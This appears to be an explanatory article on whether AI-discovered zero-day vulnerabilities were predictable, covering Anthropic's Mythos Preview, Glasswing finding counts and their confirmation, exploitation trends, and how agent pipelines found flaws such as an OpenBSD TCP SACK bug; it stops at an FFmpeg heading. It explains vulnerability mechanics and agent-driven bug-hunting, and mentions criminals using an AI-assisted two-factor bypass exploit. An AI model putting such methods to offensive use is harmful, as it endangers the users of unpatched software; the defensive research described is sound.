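# Are AI-Discovered Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Surprising, or What the Cost Trend Predicted?

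## What is a zero-day, and what would make an AI finding one surprising?

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about. No patch exists, so whoever finds the flaw first can use it against machines that run the software. The name refers to the "zero days" users have had to prepare. Finding such flaws has long required expertise that only a few specialists have. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described the model as a leap in this skill. It also opened a programme of the same name that gave selected organisations the model for defensive use.

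Some security researchers saw the news that AI had found zero-days as a break with everything that had come before, while others thought it was roughly what anyone watching the price and quality of AI models should have expected. Judging between these views requires defining some terms and deciding what "surprising" means.

### A length that nobody checked

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its designers meant to prevent. (NIST, the US standards institute, also includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls in its glossary definition of *vulnerability*.) Such a flaw can be very small, as it was in Heartbleed, one of the best-known examples.

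It sat in OpenSSL, a library that a great many servers use to encrypt traffic. A computer connected to a server can send a "heartbeat", a short message that the server sends straight back to show that the connection still works. Along with the message goes a number stating its length. OpenSSL copied back as many bytes as the number stated and never compared the number with the message that had actually arrived. Someone could send one byte, state a length of sixty thousand, and receive the byte followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory, which might include private keys. OpenSSL's *SECADV 20140407* (2014) put the leak at up to 64 kilobytes. The missing check, which NIST's *BF Specification of CVE-2014-0160 Heartbleed* sets out, comes down to one comparison:

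1 + 2 + payload + 16 ≤ length of the record received

The payload is the stated length, and the other terms are the bytes for the message type, the length field and some padding.

In December 2025 the security company AISLE reported the same kind of mistake in the same library, this time found by an AI system. An encrypted message can carry an initialisation vector, a value needed to decrypt it. OpenSSL copied that value into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fitted. A value that was too long made the program write past the end of the space, which is usually worse than reading past it, as Heartbleed did. The excess can crash the program, and Mraz (2026) warned in *OpenSSL Security Advisory* that it might let an attacker run code. OpenSSL copied the value before authenticating anything, so an attacker needed no key. According to AISLE's *OpenSSL Stack Overflow*, the company's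 system found all twelve vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's January 2026 release.

Until AISLE reported it, this flaw was a zero-day. When OpenSSL published the patch on 27 January 2026, it became an n-day, a publicly known flaw still present on every machine whose owner had not updated. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, points out that n-days do a large share of the real harm because the patch shows attackers where to look. An exploit is the working code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain an unauthorised effect. The CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program keeps one public record for each vulnerability in its catalogue. Heartbleed is CVE-2014-0160 and AISLE's overflow is CVE-2025-15467.

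Most records also carry a severity rating, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System's scale of 0 to 10. In its current versions, a score below 4.0 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* cautions that the score measures severity, not risk. The rating for a single flaw can also differ between scales and between versions of the same scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), an entry in the catalogue of Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives Heartbleed 7.5 (high) on version 3 and 5.0 (medium) on version 2. OpenSSL rated AISLE's overflow High on its own scale, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15467* (2026) lists it as critical. OpenSSL rated another overflow in the same release only Moderate, because it affects files that hold private keys, which people rarely accept from strangers. Any count of the "high-severity"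 flaws a model has found therefore depends partly on which ratings are used.

### What a search consumes

Before language models, much of the automated search for such flaws was fuzzing, which means running a program on a very large number of generated inputs and checking for crashes. Fuzzing depends on a crash oracle, a tool such as AddressSanitizer that reliably detects memory errors. Fuzzing tends to miss errors that only very unusual inputs trigger, because random variation almost never produces those inputs. Anthropic reported that testing tools had run one faulty line in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, five million times without catching the problem.

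A language model instead reads the source code, guesses where it might go wrong, and runs the program to test the guess. A run is one attempt by one AI agent at one target. The scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the output. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units about the size of a short word, and companies bill by the token. Customers are buying inference compute, the computation spent on using a trained model, as opposed to training it.

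Anthropic set Mythos Preview's price at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let the model use up to 100 million tokens on each attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network. Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, put an attempt at $12,500, which is the price if the model writes all 100 million tokens. Reading them all would cost $2,500. A real attempt involves both reading and writing, so one that used the full allowance would cost something between those two figures.

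Anyone with money can now buy more searching for vulnerabilities. This used to be much harder because finding critical ones depended on scarce expert labour, which *Vulnerabilities and exploits* (2026) describes as the central bottleneck in the field's history.

### Finding a flaw and using it

People arguing about Mythos Preview often confuse two abilities that the research group Epoch AI separated. Vulnerability discovery means noticing that the OpenSSL code never checks the length. Exploit development means building the exact input that uses this mistake to take control of the machine. An attacker needs both abilities, but a defender can often patch the flaw with discovery alone.

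A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous top model, had found a set of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, but succeeded in two of several hundred attempts to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits, plus 29 cases of partial control. The test used a stripped-down harness without the browser's sandbox, so these were not attacks on a complete Firefox. Mythos Preview also found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences prevented it from turning any of them into a remote exploit, even after several thousand scans.

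Success is also easier to measure for exploits than for discovery. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan describes a typical check for an exploit. The attacked program has no ordinary way to open a network connection, so if a connection arrives, the exploit worked. Researchers can run this check thousands of times and report a success rate. They can't calculate what share of a large program's flaws have been discovered, because nobody knows how many it contains. AddressSanitizer can confirm a reported memory error, but not a login procedure that admits people it should turn away, because nothing crashes.

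Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building. It found no benchmark that could still separate the best models at finding vulnerabilities in source code, so for discovery it relied on counts of reported flaws and accounts from companies that had used Mythos. It concludes that Mythos is a clear advance in building exploits, but that its advance in finding vulnerabilities is unclear. Evidence of a jump in exploitation therefore doesn't establish that the zero-days themselves were unforeseeable.

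### A break, or the next step

Carlini and colleagues called Mythos Preview a "watershed moment" for security. They work for Anthropic, which sells the model. The flaws it found had survived in some of the most heavily audited code in the world, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each on a five-level severity scale. The two older models each reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Engineers with no security training asked it for a serious vulnerability in the evening and had a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for any of this; the ability came with general improvement at code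 and reasoning. On this view, the model marked a difference in kind because expertise no longer limited who could attack what.

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan took the other side in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), calling the model "a real but incremental step". Their point was that people lose sight of how far models have come when they judge each one against the one before, not that the step was unimportant. They wrote that last year's models could perhaps have found these flaws, but the models of five years ago could not, and that it had been clear for a while that the ability was coming. Heelan had made a similar prediction three months before the announcement, after agents built on two commercial models produced more than 40 exploits for a previously unknown flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter. He expected attackers to become limited by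 the number of tokens they could buy, and wrote that he "would be more surprised if this isn't industrialised by LLMs" than if it is. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay from the week before the announcement, gives a reason to expect this: the work consists largely of matching code against known types of bug and then checking whether an attacker can reach them, and language models are unusually good at that sort of search.

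Breunig's version centres on cost. If models keep finding flaws for as long as someone keeps paying, then defenders have to outspend attackers to stay secure, and a sudden increase in spending will produce many findings at once.

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Those who wrote of a "watershed moment" also wrote that "the trajectory is clear" and that they expected it to continue. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model "a step up" in a field where performance was already improving fast, a description both sides could accept, since an event can be enormously important and still be predictable. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* frames the real disagreement as whether Mythos Preview was significantly better than existing models.

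### Three things "surprising" could mean

Judging whether the findings came earlier than trends implied requires a trend line drawn before April 2026 and a measure that applies to models released before and after that date. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which appeared before the findings, is one possible baseline. It reported that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The gap to measure is how much earlier a model this good arrived than the trend predicted. For exploit-building, Epoch AI put that gap at about seven months, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If the underlying ability doubled every eight months, arriving seven months early would mean a model 2^(7/8), or about 1.8, times as capable as expected. That is a noticeable jump, but far smaller than the jump implied by arriving several years early.

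In April, only Mythos Preview had finished AISI's simulated network attack from start to end. By July, according to Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, AISI counted four publicly released closed models that had done so, and one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

The number of findings could also be surprising if it were higher than the money spent would predict. In the simplest case, the number of findings is the yield per dollar multiplied by the dollars spent, so we can't tell from a rise in the total whether the model improved without also knowing the spending. Epoch AI counted about 3.6 times as many high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations in May 2026 as in the 2025 baseline (a 262% increase). But Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in usage credits. If spending on the search had also risen to 3.6 times its earlier level, an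 unchanged model with a constant yield would have produced the same increase. If yields fall as the easy flaws run out, spending would have had to rise further to produce it.

To settle this, we would need to know the full cost of a search, including failed runs, and how many confirmed findings it produced. It would be even better to compare those results with an older model's on the same code and budget. In January, Heelan asked the AI companies for similar figures, such as how many billion tokens they had used on the Linux kernel or Firefox and how many exploits that had produced. He said he would welcome the figures even if the number of exploits was zero.

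The hardest claim to support is that the 2026 models found flaws that nobody could have found earlier on any budget. A flaw's age does not show this, because an old flaw may just be in code that nobody competent had examined. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, as relatively simple. They conclude that models will search even the files that people skip because they assume someone must have already checked them.

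A proper test would be to give an older model the code as it stood before the patch, with a large budget and no hints. A single success would refute the claim for that flaw, but a failure would prove less, because more runs might have succeeded. In *The day after the zero-days* (2026), Niels Provos, who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998, reports that he found the bug again with several other models, one of them open-weight. This is evidence against the claim, but it isn't decisive, because he already knew there was a bug to find.

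"Earlier budget" should include spending on people as well as models. If a good specialist could have found a flaw in two months of paid work, it could already be found, just for more money. A flaw was beyond any earlier budget only if the older methods had no chance of finding it on any attempt, since even a tiny chance per attempt becomes a near certainty with enough attempts.

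## What have AI systems found, and how much of it is confirmed?

AI systems were finding zero-days before Mythos Preview. In August 2025 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams entered automated systems that searched open-source programs for flaws the organisers had planted. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Five months later OpenSSL patched twelve flaws that AISLE's system had found. Those numbers are small enough for people to check every flaw. Companies have since announced much larger totals, many of which include flaws that nobody has checked.

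### From dozens to thousands

In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (March 2026), Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues wrote that Claude had found more than 500 zero-days in well-tested open-source software. They focused on Firefox, where Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 bugs from Opus 4.6 and that all of them were real. A real bug isn't always a vulnerability, so the total depends on whether one counts all bugs (112), vulnerabilities (22) or only high-severity vulnerabilities (14).

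In April Anthropic raised its claim to thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could describe almost none of them. For some of the rest, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a document it promised to release later. Once the document is released, outsiders can use the hash to check that Anthropic already had it in April, but until then they can't judge whether the flaw is serious.

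Mozilla's figures are easier to trust because Mozilla maintains the code and has to fix whatever it accepts. Garrity recounts in *The First CVE Wave* (2026) that Mozilla's developers had been using frontier models on Firefox since February and then tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla reported 271 vulnerabilities from Mythos Preview, about twelve times the 22 from Opus 4.6. That increase doesn't measure how much the model improved, because we don't know how much was spent to reach each total.

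Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, looked for the same surge in public records. By May, year-to-date CVE counts had risen 563% for Chrome, 181% for VMware, 170% for Apache and 157% for Mozilla. CVEs issued through GitHub, which hosts much open-source software, had risen 476%. GitHub's staff said no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume, so one company's campaign can't explain the rise. Garrity thought AI was the most likely cause, though he had no firm confirmation of which tools were behind the Chrome figures.

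Big software suppliers patched more flaws over the summer. Oracle patched 1,449 in July, up from 309 in July 2025, and Microsoft fixed a record 622, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). Microsoft credited AI for its increase. In September it fixed 966, according to Ahmed's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday Fixes 966 Vulnerabilities, Including 2 Exploited 0-Days* (2026). These totals include flaws found without AI, so they give only an upper limit on AI's contribution. The companies did much of the searching themselves. Google itself reported 401 of the 433 Chrome flaws in July, according to a Bloomberg story in Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication.

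The best-documented recent case is nginx, which handles traffic for roughly a third of all websites. On 17 November researchers disclosed five flaws in it, each with a working exploit, and F5, the company behind nginx, released patches the same day. *It's NGINX's turn to cause vulnpocalypse headaches* (Otto, 2026) explains the worst flaw, which F5 rated 9.2 out of 10. HTTP/2, a protocol for carrying many requests over one connection, gives a server credit that limits how much data it may send. In some circumstances nginx added unused credit back to the total without checking whether the total exceeded the protocol's maximum. A later subtraction should have given a negative number, but the code used arithmetic that has no negative numbers, so the result was an enormous positive number. Triggering the error in the demonstration took about 128 gigabytes of traffic, which helps explain why ordinary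 testing had missed it since 2015.

The security company Xint found four of the five flaws with an automated system. A researcher ran it on about 50,000 lines of nginx code, and it produced severe findings 90 minutes later and a working exploit within another ten minutes. Xint's chief executive, Brian Pak, said others had used AI on nginx without finding this critical bug. Ohfeld and Schwartz's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in NGINX* (2026), written for the security company Wiz, lists five teams that independently found the two critical flaws, which is hard to reconcile with Pak's claim. Wiz attributed the coincidence to AI's improving ability to trace memory errors. Wiz says it used AI models to validate its own findings, which is a weaker claim than having found them with AI. Otto also mentions a critical Java flaw from the day before, and a run of flaws that led some people to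 call October "Black October", but doesn't attribute either to AI.

### What 198 reports can support

When Anthropic announced in April that its model had found thousands of severe flaws, people had reviewed only a small part of them. The estimate was based on 198 reports that security contractors hired by Anthropic had examined by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues estimated that there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity if the same held for the remaining findings.

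The way the 198 reports were selected is a bigger weakness than their number. Anthropic first triaged the bugs itself and sent the most severe ones to the contractors, so the reports were probably not a random sample and may have been the ones with the clearest evidence. In a random sample of that size, 89% agreement would have a 95% margin of error of only about four percentage points either way.

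Severity ratings also depend on who assigns them. A contractor sees the report and the code, while a maintainer usually knows better how people run the software and what an attacker could reach. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German article that checks VulnCheck's criticisms against Anthropic's own data, reports an analysis cited by VulnCheck in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severe. A discount of that size would remove a little under half of the severe flaws in Anthropic's April estimate. That would still leave a very large number, but the "89% agreement" figure makes the ratings look more reliable than they are.

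### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic has since published a dashboard and a ledger of individual findings. The largest figure on the dashboard is for candidates, which Anthropic (2026) defines as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. The dashboard listed 37,966 candidates on 2 November 2026, up from 23,019 in May. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the results of the outside review, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds the CVEs and known attacks.

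| Stage | Number | Who made the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | – |
| Valid after that review | 6,009 | The security firms |
| Reported to maintainers, in 680 projects | 5,087 | Anthropic |
| Patched | 629 | The maintainers |
| CVEs credited to Anthropic (9 November) | 442 | VulnCheck |
| Of those, exploited by attackers | 2 | VulnCheck |

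Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2% (6,009 of 6,376) covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms had reviewed. The rate for the other 31,590 could be very different. The rows also aren't all subsets of one another, because some projects asked for raw findings, and KIberblick reports that nearly 5,000 reports went to maintainers without outside review. Many of the flaws reported to maintainers are therefore not among the 6,009.

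VulnCheck found it odd that the true positive rate had risen while withdrawals and duplicates increased. The figures in EconoTimes partly support that suspicion. On 26 August, the dashboard showed 5,008 reviewed findings, of which 4,576 were valid. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 1,368 more, but the number of valid findings had grown by 1,433. At least 65 older findings must therefore have changed status, or Anthropic must have changed how it counts. Either could have a good explanation, such as maintainers accepting reports that a reviewer had doubted.

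Duplicates matter more when counting zero-days, because a flaw that someone else had already reported wasn't a zero-day. Anthropic counts duplicates as true positives, which makes sense for judging whether the model finds real flaws. VulnCheck gives the number of duplicates as 1,654 in one place and 1,670 in another, and calls this 4.4% of all findings. But most of those findings are still private, and the share is about 23% when measured against the 7,349 entries in the public ledger. Some duplicates may be Claude reporting the same flaw twice, but others are not. In an earlier look at the ledger, VulnCheck found several flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them, and recalled an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

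VulnCheck in turn understated Anthropic's record by counting 217 fixes, the number of ledger entries with the status "fixed". Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic recommends patches as a more reliable measure of impact than true positives, because a vendor can mark a report valid or invalid by mistake, but it warns that patches lag behind.

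Maintainers can judge AI-reported vulnerabilities very differently from the company reporting them, as happened with curl, a data-transfer tool that is one of the most heavily tested programs in existence. Mythos first reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains it, and his security team accepted one, of low severity. According to VulnCheck, in a later batch of 34 published reports from Anthropic, the project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. It had therefore rejected about three quarters of the 25 it had assessed. This rate wouldn't carry over to ordinary software, because curl is an unusually hard target and its reports came partly from a scanner that leaves validation to the project. But Anthropic and Stenberg clearly meant different things by "confirmed". Stenberg has also said that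 earlier AI tools led to hundreds of bug fixes in curl.

Checking findings before reporting them seems to help a lot. KIberblick, which runs a small AI-assisted search, cross-checks every finding and attaches a reproducible demonstration. It has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% of the flaws Anthropic has reported. However, KIberblick stands to gain from this comparison, and a project can handle a few reports much more easily than hundreds.

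### Which flaws reach the public record

The statistic that sceptics quote most comes from VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* describes it as 126 published CVEs out of more than 23,000 Glasswing findings, or about 0.5%. But those findings were candidates, and Anthropic had not shared most of them outside the company. The Next Web notes that the 126 came from the 1,611 entries then in the public ledger, a rate of 8%. That is still low, but it covers only flaws that a maintainer could have known about.

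On 15 April, VulnCheck found 40 CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly attributed to Glasswing. By 9 November, it had gathered 442 from CVE records, advisories, Linux kernel commits and the ledger. A CVE count also misses some fixes. In May, only 88 of the 97 patches Anthropic knew of had a CVE or a GitHub advisory, according to the dashboard text that Coopersmith quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

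The 442 are about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs that VulnCheck counted for the year so far. In September, experts projected about 96,000 for all of 2026, and the count had nearly reached that by early November. Anthropic's own reports to open-source projects therefore account for almost none of the general surge. Its Glasswing partners may account for more, because vulnerabilities that a company like Microsoft or Cisco finds in its own products with Mythos don't appear in Anthropic's ledger, and the company can patch them without crediting anyone.

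### What attackers have used

VulnCheck identified 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery across two datasets, one kept by Garrity and one by the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of these vulnerabilities (1.3%), roughly the rate for all vulnerabilities in the same period. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%, so attackers may exploit AI-found flaws somewhat more or less often than others.

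One of the exploited flaws Garrity describes is in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications. Naveen Sunkavally found it with a few simple prompts to Claude and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". As that split suggests, "AI-discovered" can mean anything from a system running alone to a specialist using a model for a first read of the code.

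VulnCheck also found that exploitation had grown much more slowly than disclosure. It logged 495 known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while published CVEs grew by 45%. Around 200 CVEs were known to have been exploited within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Carrier Management reported that the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws showed no rise by late July.

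Two months later, on 30 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported a clearer increase, using data from January to August. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,477 in July and 10,740 in August, many of them from a handful of suppliers such as Oracle and the router company Totolink. Attackers exploited 141 distinct vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's news report *Google* (2026).

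Google Threat Intelligence Group defines "zero-day" more narrowly, counting only flaws that someone maliciously exploited before a patch was available. That would exclude nearly all of the flaws from Mythos Preview, since defenders found them and nobody is known to have used them in an attack. So Google's nearly flat count is consistent with an increase in zero-days found under the broader definition.

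On that definition, zero-days rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August, as Mascellino reports in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Exploited flaws of all kinds rose from 10.5 a month to 18, so n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7. Google's researchers suggested that attackers may find it easier to have AI compare software versions and study patches than search for new flaws.

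In the same study, half of the flaws that Google identified as probably AI-discovered let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others. On Google's own risk scale, 58% of the AI-discovered flaws were medium risk and 39% were low, compared with 28% and 69% of the rest. About 3% of each group rated above medium. Google thought much of the difference arose because researchers point their agents mostly at critical infrastructure. It also said that public data undercounts AI discoveries, so the comparison group must contain some AI-discovered flaws.

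Google called confirmed exploitation of AI-discovered flaws an early indicator, not yet an established trend. Its main example was a flaw that Hacktron AI's agent had found autonomously, on the defenders' side, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Attackers then used it as an n-day, a flaw exploited after it becomes public. One group was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more followed within the week. They used it to gain higher privileges, steal data and install further malware, including cryptocurrency miners.

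Google also tracked more than 1,500 flaws in AI software, as distinct from flaws found by AI. Over half (782) were in frameworks for coordinating agents, and 212 were in the systems that run models. Attackers had exploited only a few, none as a zero-day. Attackers still concentrated on the edges of corporate networks, with edge and security appliances accounting for 14% of all exploited flaws.

There is one documented case of criminals with a zero-day exploit apparently developed with AI's help. Google announced it on 11 May 2026, saying it was the first time it had identified an attacker with an exploit of this kind that it believed AI had helped develop. The exploit was a Python program designed to bypass two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source administration tool. The group planned to use it on a large scale, but Google told the vendor, which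 issued a patch. Errors in the criminals' implementation had probably hindered them too (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Google had high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to build the exploit. Its published evidence came from the exploit's code, which had textbook formatting, detailed help text and a made-up severity score. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit.

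### Unchecked totals and slow disclosure

Bruce Schneier, who had called Mythos Preview an incremental step, was more critical by June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he accepted that the project was finding many vulnerabilities, some of them dangerous, but complained that almost none had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word. In July, Garrity concluded that AI-assisted discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". VulnCheck sells a rival kind of security information, but anyone can check its public count of CVEs.

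Anthropic replies that people can't check the findings as fast as the models produce them. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic said it had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It also had confirmed findings that it had not yet had time to report. Details stay private while maintainers work on a patch, for up to 90 days under the policy that Anthropic shortened in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). A company that fixes its own systems may publish nothing. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), but outsiders can't verify this number.

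The low patch counts have risen with time, as they should if delay were the main reason for them. In May maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws reported to them, or 6%. By November they had patched 629 of 5,087, or 12%. But the number of unpatched reports tripled over the same months, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of those are serious flaws waiting for an overworked volunteer, and others are reports that the maintainer doesn't think deserve a fix, as at curl. The totals don't show how many there are of each.

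The argument from low exploitation is also weaker because exploitation takes time. In the first half of 2026, the median time from a CVE's publication to known exploitation was 80 days. Glasswing started in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI launched bug-hunting systems in May, so the July count came too early to include most attacks that might use the results. Garrity acknowledged this. The November figure of two exploited CVEs out of 442 is better evidence, though many of those CVEs were also recent.

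Even a final count of attacks would be little evidence of whether the flaws were real or hard to find, because people who find flaws in order to patch them are trying to prevent any attacks. Garrity similarly concluded from his own data that, for now, frontier models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. His figures are evidence against the predicted wave of attacks, but they don't cast doubt on the roughly 6,000 findings that outside firms judged valid.

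Schneier's tone had changed by November. In *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026), Schneier quoted a social-media comment that 3% of all critical bugs in recorded history had been found in the past month, and added, "Yes. It is a new world out there." The comment included no source for the figure.

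## How does an AI agent find a bug that fuzzers and reviewers missed?

The flaws that Anthropic described in April all came from one fairly simple procedure, and very little in it was specific to security.

### From source code to bug report

Carlini and colleagues start by putting the program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. The isolation stops a working exploit from reaching other machines. Someone has to get each project running in its container, but after that the agent can run the program as often as it needs to.

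Before the search, Claude ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Agents then search the files in order, starting with the highest-ranked. Ranking requires a brief look at each file but avoids full runs on files that probably contain nothing. However, the money may run out before agents reach a file that was wrongly ranked low.

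Each agent then gets one file to focus on and a prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Without this division, hundreds of agents might all report the same bug. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also describes assigning one target file per job. In its prompt, Mozilla asserts that the file contains a bug and asks the model to find it and build a test case.

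The agent tests its guesses by running the program, adding debugging output or using a debugger as needed. It repeats this until it concludes that there is no bug or writes a report with an input that demonstrates one. This loop probably uses most of the tokens.

A second agent then checks whether the reported bug is "real and interesting". This takes one more run, but saves an expert's time by filtering out bugs that are technically valid and affect almost nobody. Finally, the human contractors review the report. They find no new bugs and slow disclosure, but they spare maintainers many bad reports.

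Carlini and colleagues explain what these steps are for but don't measure how much each contributes. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the scaffold matters. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested two systems, both using GPT-5.4, on 110 known flaws in C and C++ code. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, could explore the code freely and found 66. RepoAudit, a specialised tool that takes the model through a fixed sequence of prompts, found two.

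The free-roaming agents had trouble with large files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, Codex and Claude Code both searched for functions that allocate memory, but missed the relevant one because the project had written its own allocation function. When the researchers supplied a list of such functions, Codex's detection rate for memory leaks rose from 68% to 90%. An agent can evidently miss a flaw it is able to reason about well because it doesn't know what to look for in an unfamiliar project.

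### OpenBSD: before and after at once

The 27-year-old flaw was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol that much of the internet uses to deliver data reliably. TCP numbers every byte so that the receiver can acknowledge what has arrived. With selective acknowledgement (SACK), the receiver can acknowledge separate ranges, and the sender resends only the gaps. OpenBSD keeps a list of these gaps, called holes. When a SACK arrives, OpenBSD deletes any hole that the acknowledged range fills, and adds a new hole to the end of the list if the range reveals a further gap.

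The code had two mistakes. It checked where an acknowledged range ended but not where it started. This was normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10. The code also attached each new hole to the last hole on the list without checking that the list still had any holes. If a single SACK deleted the only hole and then added another, OpenBSD would write through a null pointer and crash.

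That should have been impossible. The range had to start at or before the start of the hole to delete it, but after the highest byte acknowledged so far to add a new one. That byte lies beyond the hole, so no ordinary number can meet both conditions.

But TCP's numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign, which works only if they are less than half the circle apart. Suppose the circle had 16 numbers instead of 2^32, so that the result of a subtraction had to fit between −8 and 7. Let the hole start at 2 and the highest acknowledged byte be 4, and let a range start at 10:

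- 10 − 2 = 8, which doesn't fit and wraps to −8, so 10 counts as before 2.
- 4 − 10 = −6, so 4 counts as before 10.

The range therefore starts both before the hole and after the last acknowledged byte. Real connections never produce numbers so far apart, but the missing check let an attacker send a number that far from the others.

Random testing would rarely reach this state. At full size, the number of starting values that satisfy both comparisons roughly equals the number of bytes between the start of the hole and the highest acknowledged byte. If that distance is 1,000 bytes, about one random value in four million will work. A fuzzer can make four million attempts, but each would also need a live connection with exactly one hole and a range that ended in the right place. Payer's *From “What The Fuzz?” To “All The Fuzz!”* describes fuzzing as having moved from random changes to modelling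 a program's state and environment, which finding this flaw would require.

Plevinsky and Vainshtein (2019), in *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD*, had already studied this function for the security company Check Point. They found a different problem, in which an attacker could make the list of holes so long that adding to it overloaded the processor. The Check Point Research entry for that problem reprints the lines containing the flaw found later, including a programmer's comment that the last hole is "not NULL", meaning that it exists. The comment was wrong in one very unusual case, and anyone who trusted it had no reason to look for that case.

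The patch from OpenBSD (2026) adds the missing check on the start of the range and tests whether the last hole exists. Plura notes in *OpenBSD 7.9* that the fix took three lines and that OpenBSD labelled it a reliability fix. The flaw let attackers crash a machine but not take it over. It was the most serious of several dozen findings from a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000.

### FFmpeg: slice number 65,535

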